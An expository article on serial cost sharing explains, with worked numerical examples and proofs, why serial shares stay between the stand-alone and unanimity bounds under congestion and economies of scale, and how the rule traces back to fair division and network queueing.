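# Serial cost sharing and the unanimity and stand-alone guarantees

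## Sharing a cost, and what an agent can be promised in advance

When several users share a facility, somebody has to decide how much of its cost each of them pays. Airports face this problem when they set landing fees, universities when they bill departments for computing, and water agencies when they build one reservoir for navigation, flood control and power. According to Young (1985), in *Cost Allocation*, it is typical of such problems that the payments must cover the cost exactly and that there is no objective basis for attributing the cost to particular users.

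In *Serial Cost Sharing*, Moulin and Shenker (1992) proposed a formula under which a user's payment depends on its own demand and on the demands smaller than its own, so a heavy user who asks for more does not raise a light user's bill. For a wide class of costs, each user's payment falls between the cost per head if everyone demanded the same amount as that user and the cost of serving that user alone. A user can calculate both amounts before knowing what the others will demand.

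Suppose three agents (the people, firms or streams of traffic that share a cost) ask for 1, 2 and 3 units of something, and the total cost of q units is C(q) = q². They ask for 6 units in all, so they must split a cost of 36. An equal split charges each of them 12, which is hard on the first agent, since one unit on its own costs only 1. The familiar average-cost rule instead charges each agent in proportion to its demand. Six units cost 6 apiece, so the agents pay 6, 12 and 18. The first agent can still object. If the others had also asked for 1 unit each, the total cost would have been 9 and it would have paid 3, so half of its bill is due to the others' larger demands.

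Now suppose that the first agent must commit to its one unit before it learns what the others want, and that each of them may ask for anything from 0 to 6. Under the average-cost rule the price of a unit equals total demand, because q²/q = q. The agent therefore pays 1 if the others ask for nothing and 13 if both ask for 6. The worst-case question is how little and how much an agent may have to pay when it knows its own demand but not the others', and whether a different formula can narrow that range. *Worst Case in Voting and Bargaining* (Bogomolnaia, Holzman and Moulin, 2021) treats the pessimistic half of this question as a game between one agent and the rest of the world, which moves so as to hurt the agent. The game provides a default that an agent can fall back on when it has no idea who the others are, and does not assume that anyone really behaves this way.

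### Guarantees

In *Tight Guarantees in the Commons*, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2026) describe each agent i by a single number, its type x_i, which is usually the quantity it asks for. All types lie in one interval from L to H, here from 0 to 6. A cost function W gives the total cost W(x) for every list x = (x_1, ..., x_n) of types, and swapping two agents' types leaves that cost unchanged. In the example, W(x) = C(x_1 + x_2 + x_3). A sharing rule is a formula that splits W(x) exactly among the agents for every list of types. The model leaves out what the agents think their units are worth, so only a difference in type can justify a difference in payment.

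A guarantee is a bound on an agent's share that depends on its own type only and holds whatever the others' types are. A lower guarantee g⁻ and an upper guarantee g⁺ have to satisfy

g⁻(x_1) + ... + g⁻(x_n) ≤ W(x) ≤ g⁺(x_1) + ... + g⁺(x_n)

for every list x. If the upper bounds added up to less than the bill for some list, no formula could collect the bill without breaking one of them. If the lower bounds added up to more than the bill, no formula could hold every agent to its minimum without collecting too much.

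If all n agents have type x_i, the condition becomes n·g⁻(x_i) ≤ W(x_i, ..., x_i) ≤ n·g⁺(x_i). So no lower guarantee can exceed W(x_i, ..., x_i)/n, and no upper guarantee can fall below it. This amount is the unanimity share, what agent i would pay if everyone had its type. In the example, serving three agents who each demand x costs (3x)² = 9x², so the unanimity share is 3x², or 3, 12 and 27 for the three agents.

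So no one can promise the first agent a cap below 3. A cap of 3 is possible because the three agents' caps, 3x_1², 3x_2² and 3x_3², always add up to at least the bill, (x_1 + x_2 + x_3)². The difference is (x_1 − x_2)² + (x_1 − x_3)² + (x_2 − x_3)², which is never negative. For demands of 1, 2 and 3, the caps add up to 42, which is 6 more than the bill.

The natural floor in this example is the stand-alone share, which is the cost of serving an agent alone. The three floors are 1, 4 and 9, which add up to 14. Whatever the agents demand, their floors never add up to more than the total cost, because the square of a sum of non-negative numbers is at least the sum of their squares.

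| Demand | Stand-alone share (floor) | Unanimity share (cap) | Average-cost share when the demands are 1, 2, 3 | Highest average-cost share when the others may ask for up to 6 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 13 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 12 | 28 |
| 3 | 9 | 27 | 18 | 45 |

When the smallest possible type L is not zero, the stand-alone share becomes W(x_i, L, ..., L) − ((n−1)/n)·W(L, ..., L). An agent at L pays an equal part of the cost of n minimal users, and an agent above L also pays the whole extra cost of raising its type from L while everyone else stays there. Suppose that each of the three agents has to take at least one unit. The stand-alone share is then (x + 2)² − 6, which gives 3, 10 and 19. The second agent's range shrinks from 4–12 to 10–12 because it now knows that each of the others will take at least one unit.

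A guarantee is tight if improving it for any type would make it impossible to honour. This is the case when, for each type, the others' types can be chosen so that the bounds add up to exactly the bill. The cap 3x² is tight because the three caps add up to the bill whenever all three demands are equal. The floor x² is also tight, since the first agent's floor is the whole bill when the other two demand nothing.

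Bogomolnaia and Moulin look for the tightest bounds because a narrow range of possible cost shares makes it less risky to join and gives the other agents less influence over what one pays. The cap on a cost share protects the agent from the others, while the floor protects the others as a group by limiting how little any one agent can pay.

When the unanimity share is a valid cap, it is the only tight one, because every upper guarantee is at least as large. There can be many tight floors, however. In the running example, 12x − 12 is also a tight lower guarantee, as one can check from the fact that 12S − 36 ≤ S² for any total demand S. It sets floors of 0, 12 and 24 for the three agents, which add up to exactly 36 and so completely determine how this bill is split. An agent who asks for nothing has a floor of −12, meaning that the others may have to pay it as much as 12 for staying away. Compared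 with the stand-alone floor, this one is lower for the agent with one unit and higher for the agent with three. Bogomolnaia and Moulin think such rewards for abstinence can make sense when consumption does harm, as with pollution, but the definition of tightness doesn't determine whether to offer them.

### Congestion and economies of scale

In the example, the unanimity share is an upper bound on what an agent pays, and the stand-alone share is a lower bound. With other cost functions these roles can reverse, depending on how the extra cost an agent adds changes with the others' demands.

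A cost function is supermodular if the extra cost of raising one agent's type never falls as the others' types rise, and submodular if that extra cost never rises. Suppose two agents share the cost C(q) = q² of their total demand q, and the first raises its demand from 1 to 2. This adds 5 to the cost if the second agent demands 1 unit (from 4 to 9), and 9 if it demands 3 (from 16 to 25). Now suppose the cost is √q and the first agent raises its demand from 0 to 9. This adds 3 to the cost if the second agent demands nothing, but only 1 if it demands 16 (from 4 to 5). When the cost depends only on the total quantity, it is supermodular exactly when C is convex (each further unit costs at least as much as the one before) and submodular exactly when C is concave.

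Congestion is the standard source of supermodular costs. An extra car delays nobody on an empty road but slows everyone on a crowded one. Economies of scale give submodular costs. A telephone line or a water main is expensive to install but cheap to use more intensively, so each user makes the next cheaper to serve. In *Decreasing Serial Cost Sharing under Economies of Scale*, de Frutos (1998) describes this as a benefit that users confer on one another, and treats sharing a joint cost as sharing that benefit.

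For two agents, the unanimity cap follows from the definition of supermodularity. Take types x_1 and x_2. Moving one agent from the lower type to the higher adds at least as much cost when the other agent is at the higher type as when the other is at the lower. Because W treats the agents alike, this rearranges to 2·W(x_1, x_2) ≤ W(x_1, x_1) + W(x_2, x_2). Halving both sides shows that the two unanimity shares together cover the cost W(x_1, x_2). Bogomolnaia and Moulin extend the argument to any number of agents by induction. For submodular costs every inequality reverses, and the unanimity share becomes the only tight floor. The stand-alone share becomes a cap, which fits the intuition that an agent is worst off alone when there are economies of scale.

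De Frutos gives an example of the problem when a rule violates the unanimity floor. Three agents ask for 3, 9 and 18 units at a cost equal to the square root of the total, about 5.48. The average-cost rule charges them about 0.55, 1.64 and 3.29, while their unanimity shares are 1, 1.73 and 2.45. The two smaller agents pay less than their floors, and the largest makes up the difference even though it contributes most to the savings.

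Many costs belong to neither class. Young notes that the cost of a dam per unit of water stored typically falls until the dam reaches a critical height, then rises. As a numerical example, suppose the cost is the median of three agents' types and one agent's type rises from 1 to 3. The extra cost is 0 if the other two types are both 0, 2 if they are 0 and 3, and 0 if they are both 3.

### Where the two bounds come from

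The idea of a guaranteed share began with the problem of dividing a cake. According to the MacTutor history archive's page on *Knaster*, the Polish mathematicians Hugo Steinhaus, Bronisław Knaster and Stefan Banach took up fair division during the Second World War. Macmillan's *Cake-Division Procedures* recounts that Steinhaus found a method for three people but could not extend it to four, and that Banach and Knaster solved the general case. Their methods guarantee each of n people a piece worth at least 1/n of the cake by that person's own estimate. By the same unanimity argument, no method can guarantee more, because n people with identical tastes cannot all get more than 1/n.

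The stand-alone bound also has a separate origin in public works. In the 1930s the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American federal agency, had to divide the cost of its dams among navigation, flood control and power. The figures Young reproduces are 163.5 million dollars for navigation alone, 140.8 million for flood control alone, 250.1 million for power alone, and 412.6 million for a system serving all three. Ransmeier's 1942 study proposed that no purpose or group of purposes should be charged more than its own separate project would cost, which caps navigation's share at 163.5 million. A companion test requires each purpose to be charged at least the cost it adds to the project. For navigation this floor is 45.2 million, because a system for the other two would have cost 367.4 million. The floor is not a guarantee in the sense used here, because it depends on the demands of the other purposes,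 while the cap does not.

Gerald Faulhaber, who in 1975 used the stand-alone test to define "subsidy-free" prices for regulated utilities, denied that such prices were morally superior. As Pittman (2010) reads him in *Against the Stand-Alone-Cost Test in U.S. Freight Rail Regulation*, his concern was that customers who pay more than their stand-alone cost have a reason to leave and supply themselves, even when a single supplier is the most efficient arrangement. Bogomolnaia and Moulin seek to combine the cake-cutters' guarantee to each individual with the utility economists' limit on what an individual may gain. Research on such bounds continues in settings where money cannot be used to compensate agents. *Exact Hill Shares Are Simultaneous Guarantees* (2026) concerns the division of indivisible chores and studies a bound that depends only on an agent's own valuation and the number of agents.

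### What it means to implement a pair of guarantees

A rule implements a pair of guarantees when the lowest and highest shares each type can face under the rule are exactly the two bounds. In the running example, the average-cost rule attains the stand-alone floor, because an agent with demand x pays x² when the others ask for nothing. But the agent's share can rise to x² + 12x, which is above the unanimity cap, so the rule does not implement the pair. The serial rule implements the pair for every supermodular cost. For submodular costs it implements the same two bounds, but the stand-alone cost is the cap and the unanimity share is the floor.

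A rule implements a tight pair if its shares always stay between the pair's floor and cap. The lowest share that each type can face under the rule is itself a valid floor. It is never below the tight floor, because the shares stay within the bounds, and it cannot be higher for any type, because then the original floor would not be tight. The two floors are therefore equal, and the same reasoning applies to the cap.

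"Implement" has another meaning in mechanism design, the study of how to choose rules for self-interested participants. In that field, a mechanism implements an outcome if the participants, each acting in its own interest, end up at that outcome in equilibrium. Here the types are given, and the term does not cover which demands the agents would choose. Guarantees still constrain equilibria. As Bogomolnaia and colleagues observe, an agent who responds as well as it can to the others does at least as well as its safe option, so every equilibrium gives each agent at least what the guarantee secures. But many rules can implement the same pair, and their equilibria may be quite different.

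## How the serial rule computes each share

Under the serial rule, all n agents first split equally the cost that would arise if everyone had the smallest demand. The agent with that demand then owes nothing more. The remaining n − 1 agents split equally the extra cost of raising all their demands to the second-smallest level, and so on, until the agent with the largest demand pays for the last increase alone.

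In the running example, three agents ask for 1, 2 and 3 units at a cost of C(q) = q². If all three asked for 1 unit, the total would be 3 units and the cost 9, so each pays 3, which is agent 1's full share. Raising agents 2 and 3 to 2 units each brings the total to 5 and the cost to 25. They split the extra 16 equally, so agent 2's share is 3 + 8 = 11. Raising agent 3 to 3 units brings the total to 6 and the cost to 36. Agent 3 pays the extra 11 alone, for a share of 22. The three shares, 3, 11 and 22, add up to the total cost of 36.

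The next table compares these bills with those under the average-cost rule, and shows how both change when one agent asks for more.

| Demands | Total cost | Serial shares | Average-cost shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 36 | 3, 11, 22 | 6, 12, 18 |
| 1, 2, 6 | 81 | 3, 11, 67 | 9, 18, 54 |
| 2, 2, 3 | 49 | 12, 12, 25 | 14, 14, 21 |

When agent 3 doubles its demand from 3 to 6, the total cost rises by 45 and agent 3 pays all of it. Under the average-cost rule, the other two agents would pay 9 of that 45. The serial rule does not protect large agents in the same way when smaller agents demand more. If agent 1 raises its demand from 1 to 2, agent 2's share rises from 11 to 12 and agent 3's from 22 to 25.

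### The formula

Number the agents so that x_1 ≤ x_2 ≤ ... ≤ x_n, and let r_k be the total demand at stage k, when agents k to n all stand at x_k:

r_k = x_1 + ... + x_{k−1} + (n − k + 1)·x_k

In the example, r_1, r_2 and r_3 are 3, 5 and 6. With r_0 = 0, Hougaard and Østerdal (2007), in *Decreasing Serial Cost Sharing*, write agent i's share as

[C(r_1) − C(r_0)]/n + [C(r_2) − C(r_1)]/(n − 1) + ... + [C(r_i) − C(r_{i−1})]/(n − i + 1).

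Each term is the extra cost of one stage divided by the number of agents who split it. Collecting the terms that contain the same C(r_k) gives the closed form that de Frutos uses. Agent i pays C(r_i)/(n − i + 1) minus the sum of C(r_k)/((n − k + 1)(n − k)) over all k < i. Agent 3 therefore pays 36 − 9/6 − 25/2 = 22.

Hougaard and Østerdal assume that C(0) = 0, which excludes fixed costs, and note that the increasing rule would otherwise be discontinuous. For example, a facility might cost 12 to open but nothing if nobody uses it. In a group of three, an agent that asks for nothing pays nothing, but an agent that asks for even a tiny amount pays about 4, because the first stage splits the whole opening cost among all three.

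The rule also works when the cost depends on more than the total quantity. Let W_k be the cost W(x_1, ..., x_{k−1}, x_k, ..., x_k), in which agents k to n all have type x_k. Bogomolnaia and Moulin give a formula for any symmetric W that amounts to

share of agent i = W_1/n + (W_2 − W_1)/(n − 1) + ... + (W_i − W_{i−1})/(n − i + 1).

The shares add up to W(x). At stage k, n − k + 1 agents each pay (W_k − W_{k−1})/(n − k + 1), for a total of W_k − W_{k−1}. Adding these totals over all stages gives W_n, which is W(x).

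This formula does not require W to be supermodular or submodular. Suppose the cost is the median of three types, and the types are 1, 3 and 6. Then W_1 = 1, W_2 = 3 and W_3 = 3, so the shares are 1/3, 4/3 and 4/3. Agent 3 pays the same as agent 2 because raising its type from 3 to 6 does not change the median. W also does not have to increase with the types. If the cost is the gap between the largest and smallest types, the agent with the smallest type pays nothing, even though raising its type would shrink the gap.

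The serial formula uses only the order of the types and the cost of serving them, so each share stays the same if the types are measured on a different scale that preserves their order. Suppose three households share a water main, and each household's type is the diameter of pipe it needs. Measuring the pipes by area instead would change types of 1, 2 and 3 to 1, 4 and 9. The smallest household's share under a proportional rule would fall from a sixth of the cost to a fourteenth, but its serial share would not change.

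### Two properties that determine the rule

Bogomolnaia and Moulin define the serial rule by two properties, and the formula follows from them. Equal treatment requires agents with the same type to pay the same amount. (Their version also requires that two agents who swap types swap shares.) Independence of larger demands requires that agent i's share not change when another agent's type moves between two values that are both at least x_i. Téjédo and Truchon (2001), in *Serial Cost Sharing in Multidimensional Contexts*, treat the two properties as ethical axioms, the second of which protects small demanders from larger ones.

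Replacing every other type with x_1 doesn't change agent 1's share, because each of those types was at least x_1 before the change and equals x_1 after it. All n agents then have the same type, so by equal treatment each pays W_1/n. In the example, agent 1's share is 9/3 = 3.

To find agent 2's share, we replace the types of agents 3 to n with x_2. Agent 2's share stays the same, and agent 1 still pays W_1/n. The other n − 1 agents now all have type x_2, so they split the rest of the cost W_2 equally, each paying (W_2 − W_1/n)/(n − 1). In the example this is (25 − 3)/2 = 11. Repeating this step for each higher agent gives the remaining shares. Agent 3 pays the remaining 36 − 3 − 11 = 22.

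The formula also has both properties. Agent i's share depends only on x_1, ..., x_i, so changes among the larger types do not affect it. If two agents have the same type, the stage between them adds no cost, so they pay the same amount.

Anyone who accepts equal treatment but prefers another rule must therefore reject independence of larger demands. The case for this property is strongest under congestion, where it spares a light user from paying for the extra cost heavy users create. But under economies of scale, it prevents a light user from benefiting when heavy users ask for more. Suppose the cost is the square root of total demand and one of three agents asks for 3 units. Its serial share is 1 whether the other two ask for 3 units each or 300 each. Under the average-cost rule, its share would fall from 1 to about 0.12. Under de Frutos's decreasing serial rule, each agent's share is instead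 independent of the smaller demands.

Shenker, in *Making Greed Work in Networks*, derives the same formula from a condition that concerns only users with equal demands. The users send traffic through a single switch, and the rule divides the resulting queue among them. Shenker considers rules under which a user who sends more always lengthens its own queue and never shortens anyone else's. When two users send at the same rate, a small change in one user's rate must not affect the other's queue. The proof starts with everyone at the lowest rate and raises all the rates but the first, which leaves the first user's queue unchanged. It then repeats the step from the second-lowest rate. These steps rely on another condition, that if one user's queue does not respond to a second user's rate, it must remain unresponsive as the other users' rates rise. Shenker describes this condition as purely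 technical, but it serves much of the purpose that independence serves in the derivation above.

Both properties assume that the agents' demands are comparable. If one agent wants storage and another wants computing time, it is unclear whose demand is smaller. Téjédo and Truchon discuss earlier extensions of the rule that rank agents by their stand-alone costs and scale the larger demands down until those costs match. A natural version of independence here requires that an agent who pays less than another be unaffected when the other asks for more. Téjédo and Truchon prove that this requirement conflicts with equal treatment, so they apply it only when an agent's demand changes along a given path, for example when all its components grow in proportion.

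### Serving one unit at a time

When the cost depends only on the total quantity, one can also compute the serial shares unit by unit. The agents who still want more split each unit equally, along with its marginal cost, the amount it adds to the total cost. In the running example, the six units cost 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. All three agents split the first three units, which cost 9 together, so each pays 3. Agents 2 and 3 split the next two, which cost 16, so each pays another 8. Agent 3 takes the last unit and pays another 11.

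Moulin's (2002) *Axiomatic cost and surplus sharing* relates this reading to rationing, the problem of dividing a limited supply among people with competing claims. Uniform rationing gives everyone the same amount, but never more than they claimed. If the agents claim 1, 2 and 3 units but only 4 are available, they receive 1, 1.5 and 1.5. As the supply grows from 0 to 6, this method determines how the agents divide each additional unit, and the serial rule divides that unit's cost in the same proportions. Proportional rationing leads to the average-cost rule in the same way. Agent 1 then receives a sixth of every unit, including the last and most expensive one, and pays a sixth of the total cost. Under the serial rule, its whole demand comes from the three cheapest units.

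Moulin finds such a link to a rationing method for every additive cost-sharing rule. A rule is additive if splitting two costs separately, such as construction and maintenance, gives the same bills as splitting their sum. The serial rule has this property because its formula only adds and subtracts values of the cost function, with weights that depend on the number of agents.

Suppose the first three units are free and each further unit costs 1. For demands of 1, 2 and 3, the total cost is 3 and the serial shares are 0, 1 and 2. The average-cost rule would charge agent 1 0.5, although it demands no more than an equal share of the free units. In 1994, Moulin and Shenker based an axiom called Free Lunch on this case. Hougaard and Østerdal explain that, under this axiom, an agent pays nothing if serving n agents with its demand would cost nothing, and one can then remove that agent and adjust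 the cost function without changing the other agents' bills. The serial rule is the only rule that satisfies this axiom together with additivity and the requirement that agents pay the unit price when that price is constant.

With economies of scale, the first units cost the most. In de Frutos's square-root example, with demands of 3, 9 and 18 units, the serial shares are 1, 1.79 and 2.69. The smallest agent pays nearly twice its average-cost share because all of its demand comes from the first nine units, which cost 3 of the total 5.48.

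For a general cost function, the types rise together instead of the output. *Monotonic Preference Aggregation Mechanisms for Purchasing a Shareable Resource* (2014) describes the serial share as the integral of an agent's marginal costs along a path where all demands rise from zero at the same speed and each stops at its final value. In the running example, each agent's marginal cost is twice the total demand. While all three demands rise from 0 to 1, the total demand is 3s when each stands at s, so each agent pays the integral of 6s from 0 to 1, which is 3. Agents 2 and 3 then rise from 1 to 2 with a total demand of 1 + 2s, and each pays 8 more. Agent 3 pays the last 11 as it rises from 2 to 3. When W is symmetric, agents who rise together have equal marginal costs, so this method gives the same result as splitting the extra cost of each stage equally.

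### From network switches to cost sharing

The general rule first appeared in research on computer networks, although Littlechild and Owen had already studied the same division for the special case of a runway's cost. Téjédo and Truchon trace it to Shenker's 1990 paper, *A Theoretical Analysis of Feedback Flow Control*. According to the abstract reproduced in ICIR's *Global Optimization with End-to-End Congestion*, a reading list on network congestion, the paper models traffic sources that adjust their sending rates in response to congestion signals. It compares two ways for a gateway to serve waiting packets. One is first-in, first-out, under which each source's average queue is proportional to its traffic, as under the average-cost rule. The other is Fair Share, which divides the total queue by the serial formula. Shenker explains that Fair Share is meant to give users their fair share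 of the service whatever the others do.

Two years later, Moulin and Shenker presented the formula as a general cost-sharing method and named it "serial cost sharing". In their model, a fixed group of agents shares a technology that turns one input into one output with decreasing returns, so each further unit costs more than the one before. The 1992 paper was mainly about incentives, and its central result is that no other smooth method leads to a unique equilibrium for all the preferences agents might have. Some computer scientists still use the older name. Mosk-Aoyama and Roughgarden call the rule the Fair Share method in *Worst-Case Efficiency Analysis of Queueing Disciplines*.

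## Why serial shares stay between the two bounds

Anyone can apply the serial formula to any symmetric cost function, but the formula keeps its promise to the agents only for some of them. Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2024), in *Dividing a Commons under Tight Guarantees*, proved that supermodularity or submodularity is enough, and their 2026 revision keeps the result. If W is supermodular, then for every agent i and every list of types,

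W(x_i, L, ..., L) − ((n−1)/n)·W(L, ..., L) ≤ share of agent i ≤ W(x_i, ..., x_i)/n.

The left side is the stand-alone share and the right side is the unanimity share. If W is submodular, both inequalities reverse. In both cases, some lists of types make the agent pay exactly the floor and others make the agent pay exactly the cap, so both bounds are tight.

Parts of this were already known. Moulin and Shenker proved the unanimity bound for costs that depend on the total quantity. In *Monotonicity and Bounds for Cost Shares under the Path Serial Rule*, Truchon and Téjédo (2002) extended the bounds to agents who each ask for several goods at once. Bogomolnaia and Moulin allow any symmetric W and any smallest type L, and ask whether the bounds could be narrower.

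The proof for supermodular costs uses the fact that an agent's serial share never falls when an agent with a smaller demand asks for more. Agents with larger demands do not affect the share. So the agent pays most when all the smaller demands rise to equal its own, and least when they are all at L.

### Two agents

Suppose agents 1 and 2 demand x_1 ≤ x_2 and share a convex cost C of their total demand. Agent 1 pays C(2x_1)/2, and agent 2 pays the rest, C(x_1 + x_2) − C(2x_1)/2. If agent 1 raises its demand slightly, the total cost grows at the rate C'(x_1 + x_2), the marginal cost at the total demand. Agent 1's own bill grows at the rate C'(2x_1). Agent 2 pays the difference, so its share grows at the rate

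C'(x_1 + x_2) − C'(2x_1).

Since C is convex and x_1 + x_2 is at least 2x_1, this rate is never negative. Agent 1 pays for its extra demand as if agent 2's demand were no larger than its own, and agent 2 pays for the congestion that its additional demand causes.

With two agents and C(q) = q², the larger demander's share rises with the smaller demand x_1 at the rate 2(x_2 − x_1). An agent with a demand of 3 pays 9 if the other asks for nothing, 14 if the other asks for 1, 17 if it asks for 2, and 18 if it asks for 3 or more. The 9 is the agent's stand-alone share, 3², and the 18 is its unanimity share, 6²/2.

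### Any number of agents

With more agents, a change in one demand affects several stages of the calculation. Agents are numbered from the smallest type to the largest, and W_k is the cost when agents k to n all have type x_k and the smaller agents keep their own types. Truchon and Téjédo compare the costs of the stages before and after agent k's type rises from a to b without passing x_{k+1}.

The stages before k do not change, so agents 1 to k − 1 pay what they paid before. Stage k changes a good deal because all n − k + 1 remaining agents now stop at b instead of a. From stage k + 1 on, agent k is the only one whose type differs.

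Agent k + 1 pays a share of 1/(n−k+1) of the increase in W_k, but W_k also counts against the next stage, which only n − k agents split. On balance, a higher W_k lowers agent k + 1's bill by 1/((n−k)(n−k+1)) of the increase, while a higher W_{k+1} raises it by 1/(n−k) of the increase. Its share therefore does not fall as long as

increase in W_k ≤ (n − k + 1) × increase in W_{k+1}.

Supermodularity guarantees this. When the n − k + 1 agents in stage k move from a to b one after another, each move adds at most what it would add if the other n − k agents already stood at x_{k+1}. That amount is the increase in W_{k+1}, so the moves together add at most n − k + 1 times that increase.

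Any agent i above agent k + 1 pays agent k + 1's share plus a portion of the later stages. None of these portions falls when agent k's type moves from a to b, because the move adds at least as much to W_i as to W_{i−1}, since the other agents' types are higher in W_i. If agent k's type passes x_{k+1}, we can split the move at that point. The two agents have the same type there, so we can swap their indices and repeat the argument.

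In the running example, when agent 1's demand rises from 1 to 2, W_1 rises from 9 to 36, W_2 from 25 to 36, and W_3 from 36 to 49. Agent 2's share rises because W_1 increases by 27 and W_2 by 11, and 27 is less than three times 11.

Bogomolnaia and Moulin reach the same conclusion by calculus. The rate at which agent i's share changes with a smaller type x_q is 1/(n−i+1) times the difference between agent q's marginal cost at stage i and a weighted average of its marginal costs at stages q to i − 1. The others' types are highest at stage i, so under supermodularity this difference is never negative. In the example, agent 1's marginal cost is 6, 10 and 12 at the three stages. The first two have equal weight and average 8, so agent 3's share rises with agent 1's type at a rate of 12 − 8 = 4.

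### The highest and the lowest share

Agent i's share does not depend on types above its own type x_i, so we can lower them all to x_i without changing the share. Raising every smaller type to x_i cannot lower the share. All n agents then have the same type and each pays the unanimity share W(x_i, ..., x_i)/n, so agent i never pays more than this amount.

For the floor, lower every smaller type to L, which can only reduce agent i's share. Let m be the number of agents who now have type x_i, including agent i. The agents at L each pay W(L, ..., L)/n, and the m agents above them also split the extra cost of their higher type. Agent i pays

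W(L, ..., L)/n + [W(x_i m times, L otherwise) − W(L, ..., L)]/m.

This has to be at least the stand-alone share. Subtracting W(L, ..., L)/n from both amounts and multiplying by m turns the claim into

W(x_i m times, L otherwise) − W(L, ..., L) ≥ m·[W(x_i, L, ..., L) − W(L, ..., L)].

The left side is the cost of raising m agents from L to x_i. If they go up one at a time, the first adds the amount in the brackets on the right. Each later one adds at least as much, because W is supermodular and the earlier agents already have higher types. So the m agents add at least m times the amount in the brackets. When m = 1 the two sides are equal, so an agent pays its floor when everyone else is at L.

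The next table follows agent 3 of the running example, whose demand stays at 3, from one bound to the other.

| Demands of the other two agents | Serial share of the agent with demand 3 |
|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 9 (stand-alone share) |
| 1 and 1 | 19 |
| 1 and 2 | 22 |
| 2 and 2 | 25 |
| 3 and 3 | 27 (unanimity share) |
| 6 and 6 | 27 |

For the original demands of 1, 2 and 3, the serial shares of 3, 11 and 22 lie between the floors of 1, 4 and 9 and the caps of 3, 12 and 27. Agent 1 pays its cap because the agent with the smallest demand always pays its unanimity share.

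The range can still be wide in a large group. If 100 agents share the cost q², an agent asking for one unit may pay anything from 1 to 100 under the serial rule. Under the average-cost rule, it would pay 595 if the others each asked for 6 units.

### Why the unanimity bound has no rival

The proof also shows that the unanimity shares always cover a supermodular cost, because the serial shares add up to W(x) and no agent's serial share exceeds their unanimity share. The unanimity share is the only tight cap, since no valid cap can be lower.

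One can also prove that the unanimity shares cover the cost without using a sharing rule, by the induction with which Bogomolnaia and Moulin extend the two-agent inequality 2·W(x_1, x_2) ≤ W(x_1, x_1) + W(x_2, x_2) to larger groups. For three agents, hold one agent's type fixed, which leaves a supermodular cost for the other two. With agent 1 fixed, the inequality gives

2·W(x_1, x_2, x_3) ≤ W(x_1, x_2, x_2) + W(x_1, x_3, x_3).

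Doing the same for agents 2 and 3 and adding the results gives 6·W(x) ≤ S, where S is the sum of W(x_i, x_j, x_j) over the six ordered pairs of different agents. Apply the two-agent inequality to each term of S, holding one of the two entries x_j fixed. Let U be the sum of the three unanimous costs W(x_i, x_i, x_i). Adding the six inequalities gives 2S ≤ S + 2U, so S ≤ 2U. Hence 6·W(x) ≤ 2U, and W(x) is at most U/3, the sum of the three unanimity shares. For demands of 1, 2 and 3 and the cost q², 6·W(x) = 216, S = 228 and 2U = 252.

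A converse also holds for every continuous symmetric cost function. Bogomolnaia and Moulin prove that for each type, some tight cap equals the unanimity share at that type, and so does some tight floor. If there is only one tight cap, it must therefore equal the unanimity share at every type. So when the unanimity share is not a valid cap, there are at least two tight caps, and the same holds for floors.

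The stand-alone share is not the only tight floor, but for supermodular costs it is the only one that sets the minimum for an agent of type L, the smallest type, at W(L, ..., L)/n. The floors cannot add up to more than the bill when everyone except agent i is at L, so any floor g with this property must satisfy g(x_i) + ((n−1)/n)·W(L, ..., L) ≤ W(x_i, L, ..., L). Hence g is never above the stand-alone share. Every other tight floor sets a lower minimum for type L. One of them belongs to the mirror-image rule, which works down from the largest demand.

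Both bounds are unique only when W is a sum of separate costs, one for each agent. The floor and the cap are then the same, and each agent pays its own cost.

### Economies of scale

For submodular costs, every inequality in the proof reverses. A larger agent pays less when a smaller agent demands more, so it pays the most when the others are at L and the least when their demands have all reached its own.

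With the cost function √q and demands of 3, 11 and 22, the stages bring the total to 9, 25 and 36 units, at costs of 3, 5 and 6. Agent 1 pays 3/3 = 1, agent 2 pays 1 + 2/2 = 2, and agent 3 pays 2 + 1 = 3.

| Demand | Unanimity share (floor) | Serial share | Stand-alone share (cap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.73 |
| 11 | 1.91 | 2 | 3.32 |
| 22 | 2.71 | 3 | 4.69 |

All three agents pay less than they would by serving themselves. Agent 3 saves the most in absolute terms, 1.69, but its share is still above the 2.71 it would pay if the other two were the same size.

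The cap holds under a weaker condition than the floor does. The amount that the agents save by sharing a facility instead of building one each must never fall as their demands grow, a condition Truchon and Téjédo call increasing benefit from cooperation. At stage i, the n − i + 1 remaining agents raise their demands from x_{i−1} to x_i. Under this condition, the joint cost rises by no more than their stand-alone costs do in total, so each agent's portion of the stage is at most the increase in its own stand-alone cost. Adding up the stages, an agent's serial share is at most its stand-alone cost.

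The difference between the two conditions can matter. Suppose each of three agents may ask for at most 2 units, and the first two units cost 3 each, the next two 1 each, and the last two 2 each. This cost function is not concave. But the other condition holds, because an agent on its own would pay 3 per unit and no unit of a shared facility costs more than that. No agent therefore pays more than its stand-alone cost. If the demands are 1, 1 and 2, the total cost is 8 and the serial shares are 7/3, 7/3 and 10/3. Agent 3 pays less than its stand-alone cost of 6, but also less than its unanimity share of 4. No other rule could charge every agent at least its unanimity share here, because those shares add up to 26/3, which is more than 8.

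Truchon and Téjédo's version of the unanimity bound for several goods compares an agent with others whose demands have the same stand-alone cost as its own. They prove that the bound is a cap when incremental costs increase. When incremental costs diminish, it is a floor. The square-root example contradicts their remark that it is clearly a cap in this case, since agent 2 pays 2, which is more than its unanimity share of 1.91.

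### Groups of agents

Each agent's stand-alone bound carries over to groups when L = 0 and C(0) = 0. With economies of scale, no group pays more in total than a facility for that group alone would cost, and with congestion, no group pays less. Moulin proved the first result for a single good in 1996, and Truchon and Téjédo extended both to several goods.

The argument requires only that an agent's share always move in the same direction when others' demands increase. If everyone outside a group demands nothing, the outsiders pay nothing and the group pays exactly the cost of serving itself. Restoring the outsiders' demands never raises any member's share when there are economies of scale, and never lowers one when there is congestion.

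In the square-root example, agents 1 and 2 together pay 3, which is less than the √14 (about 3.74) that a facility for the two of them would cost. The total cost is 6, so capping the pair's payment at 3.74 means that agent 3 must pay at least 2.26, the cost it adds to a facility for the other two. This is the companion test from the Tennessee Valley Authority example. In the running example with cost q², the same pair pays 14, although it could serve itself for 9.

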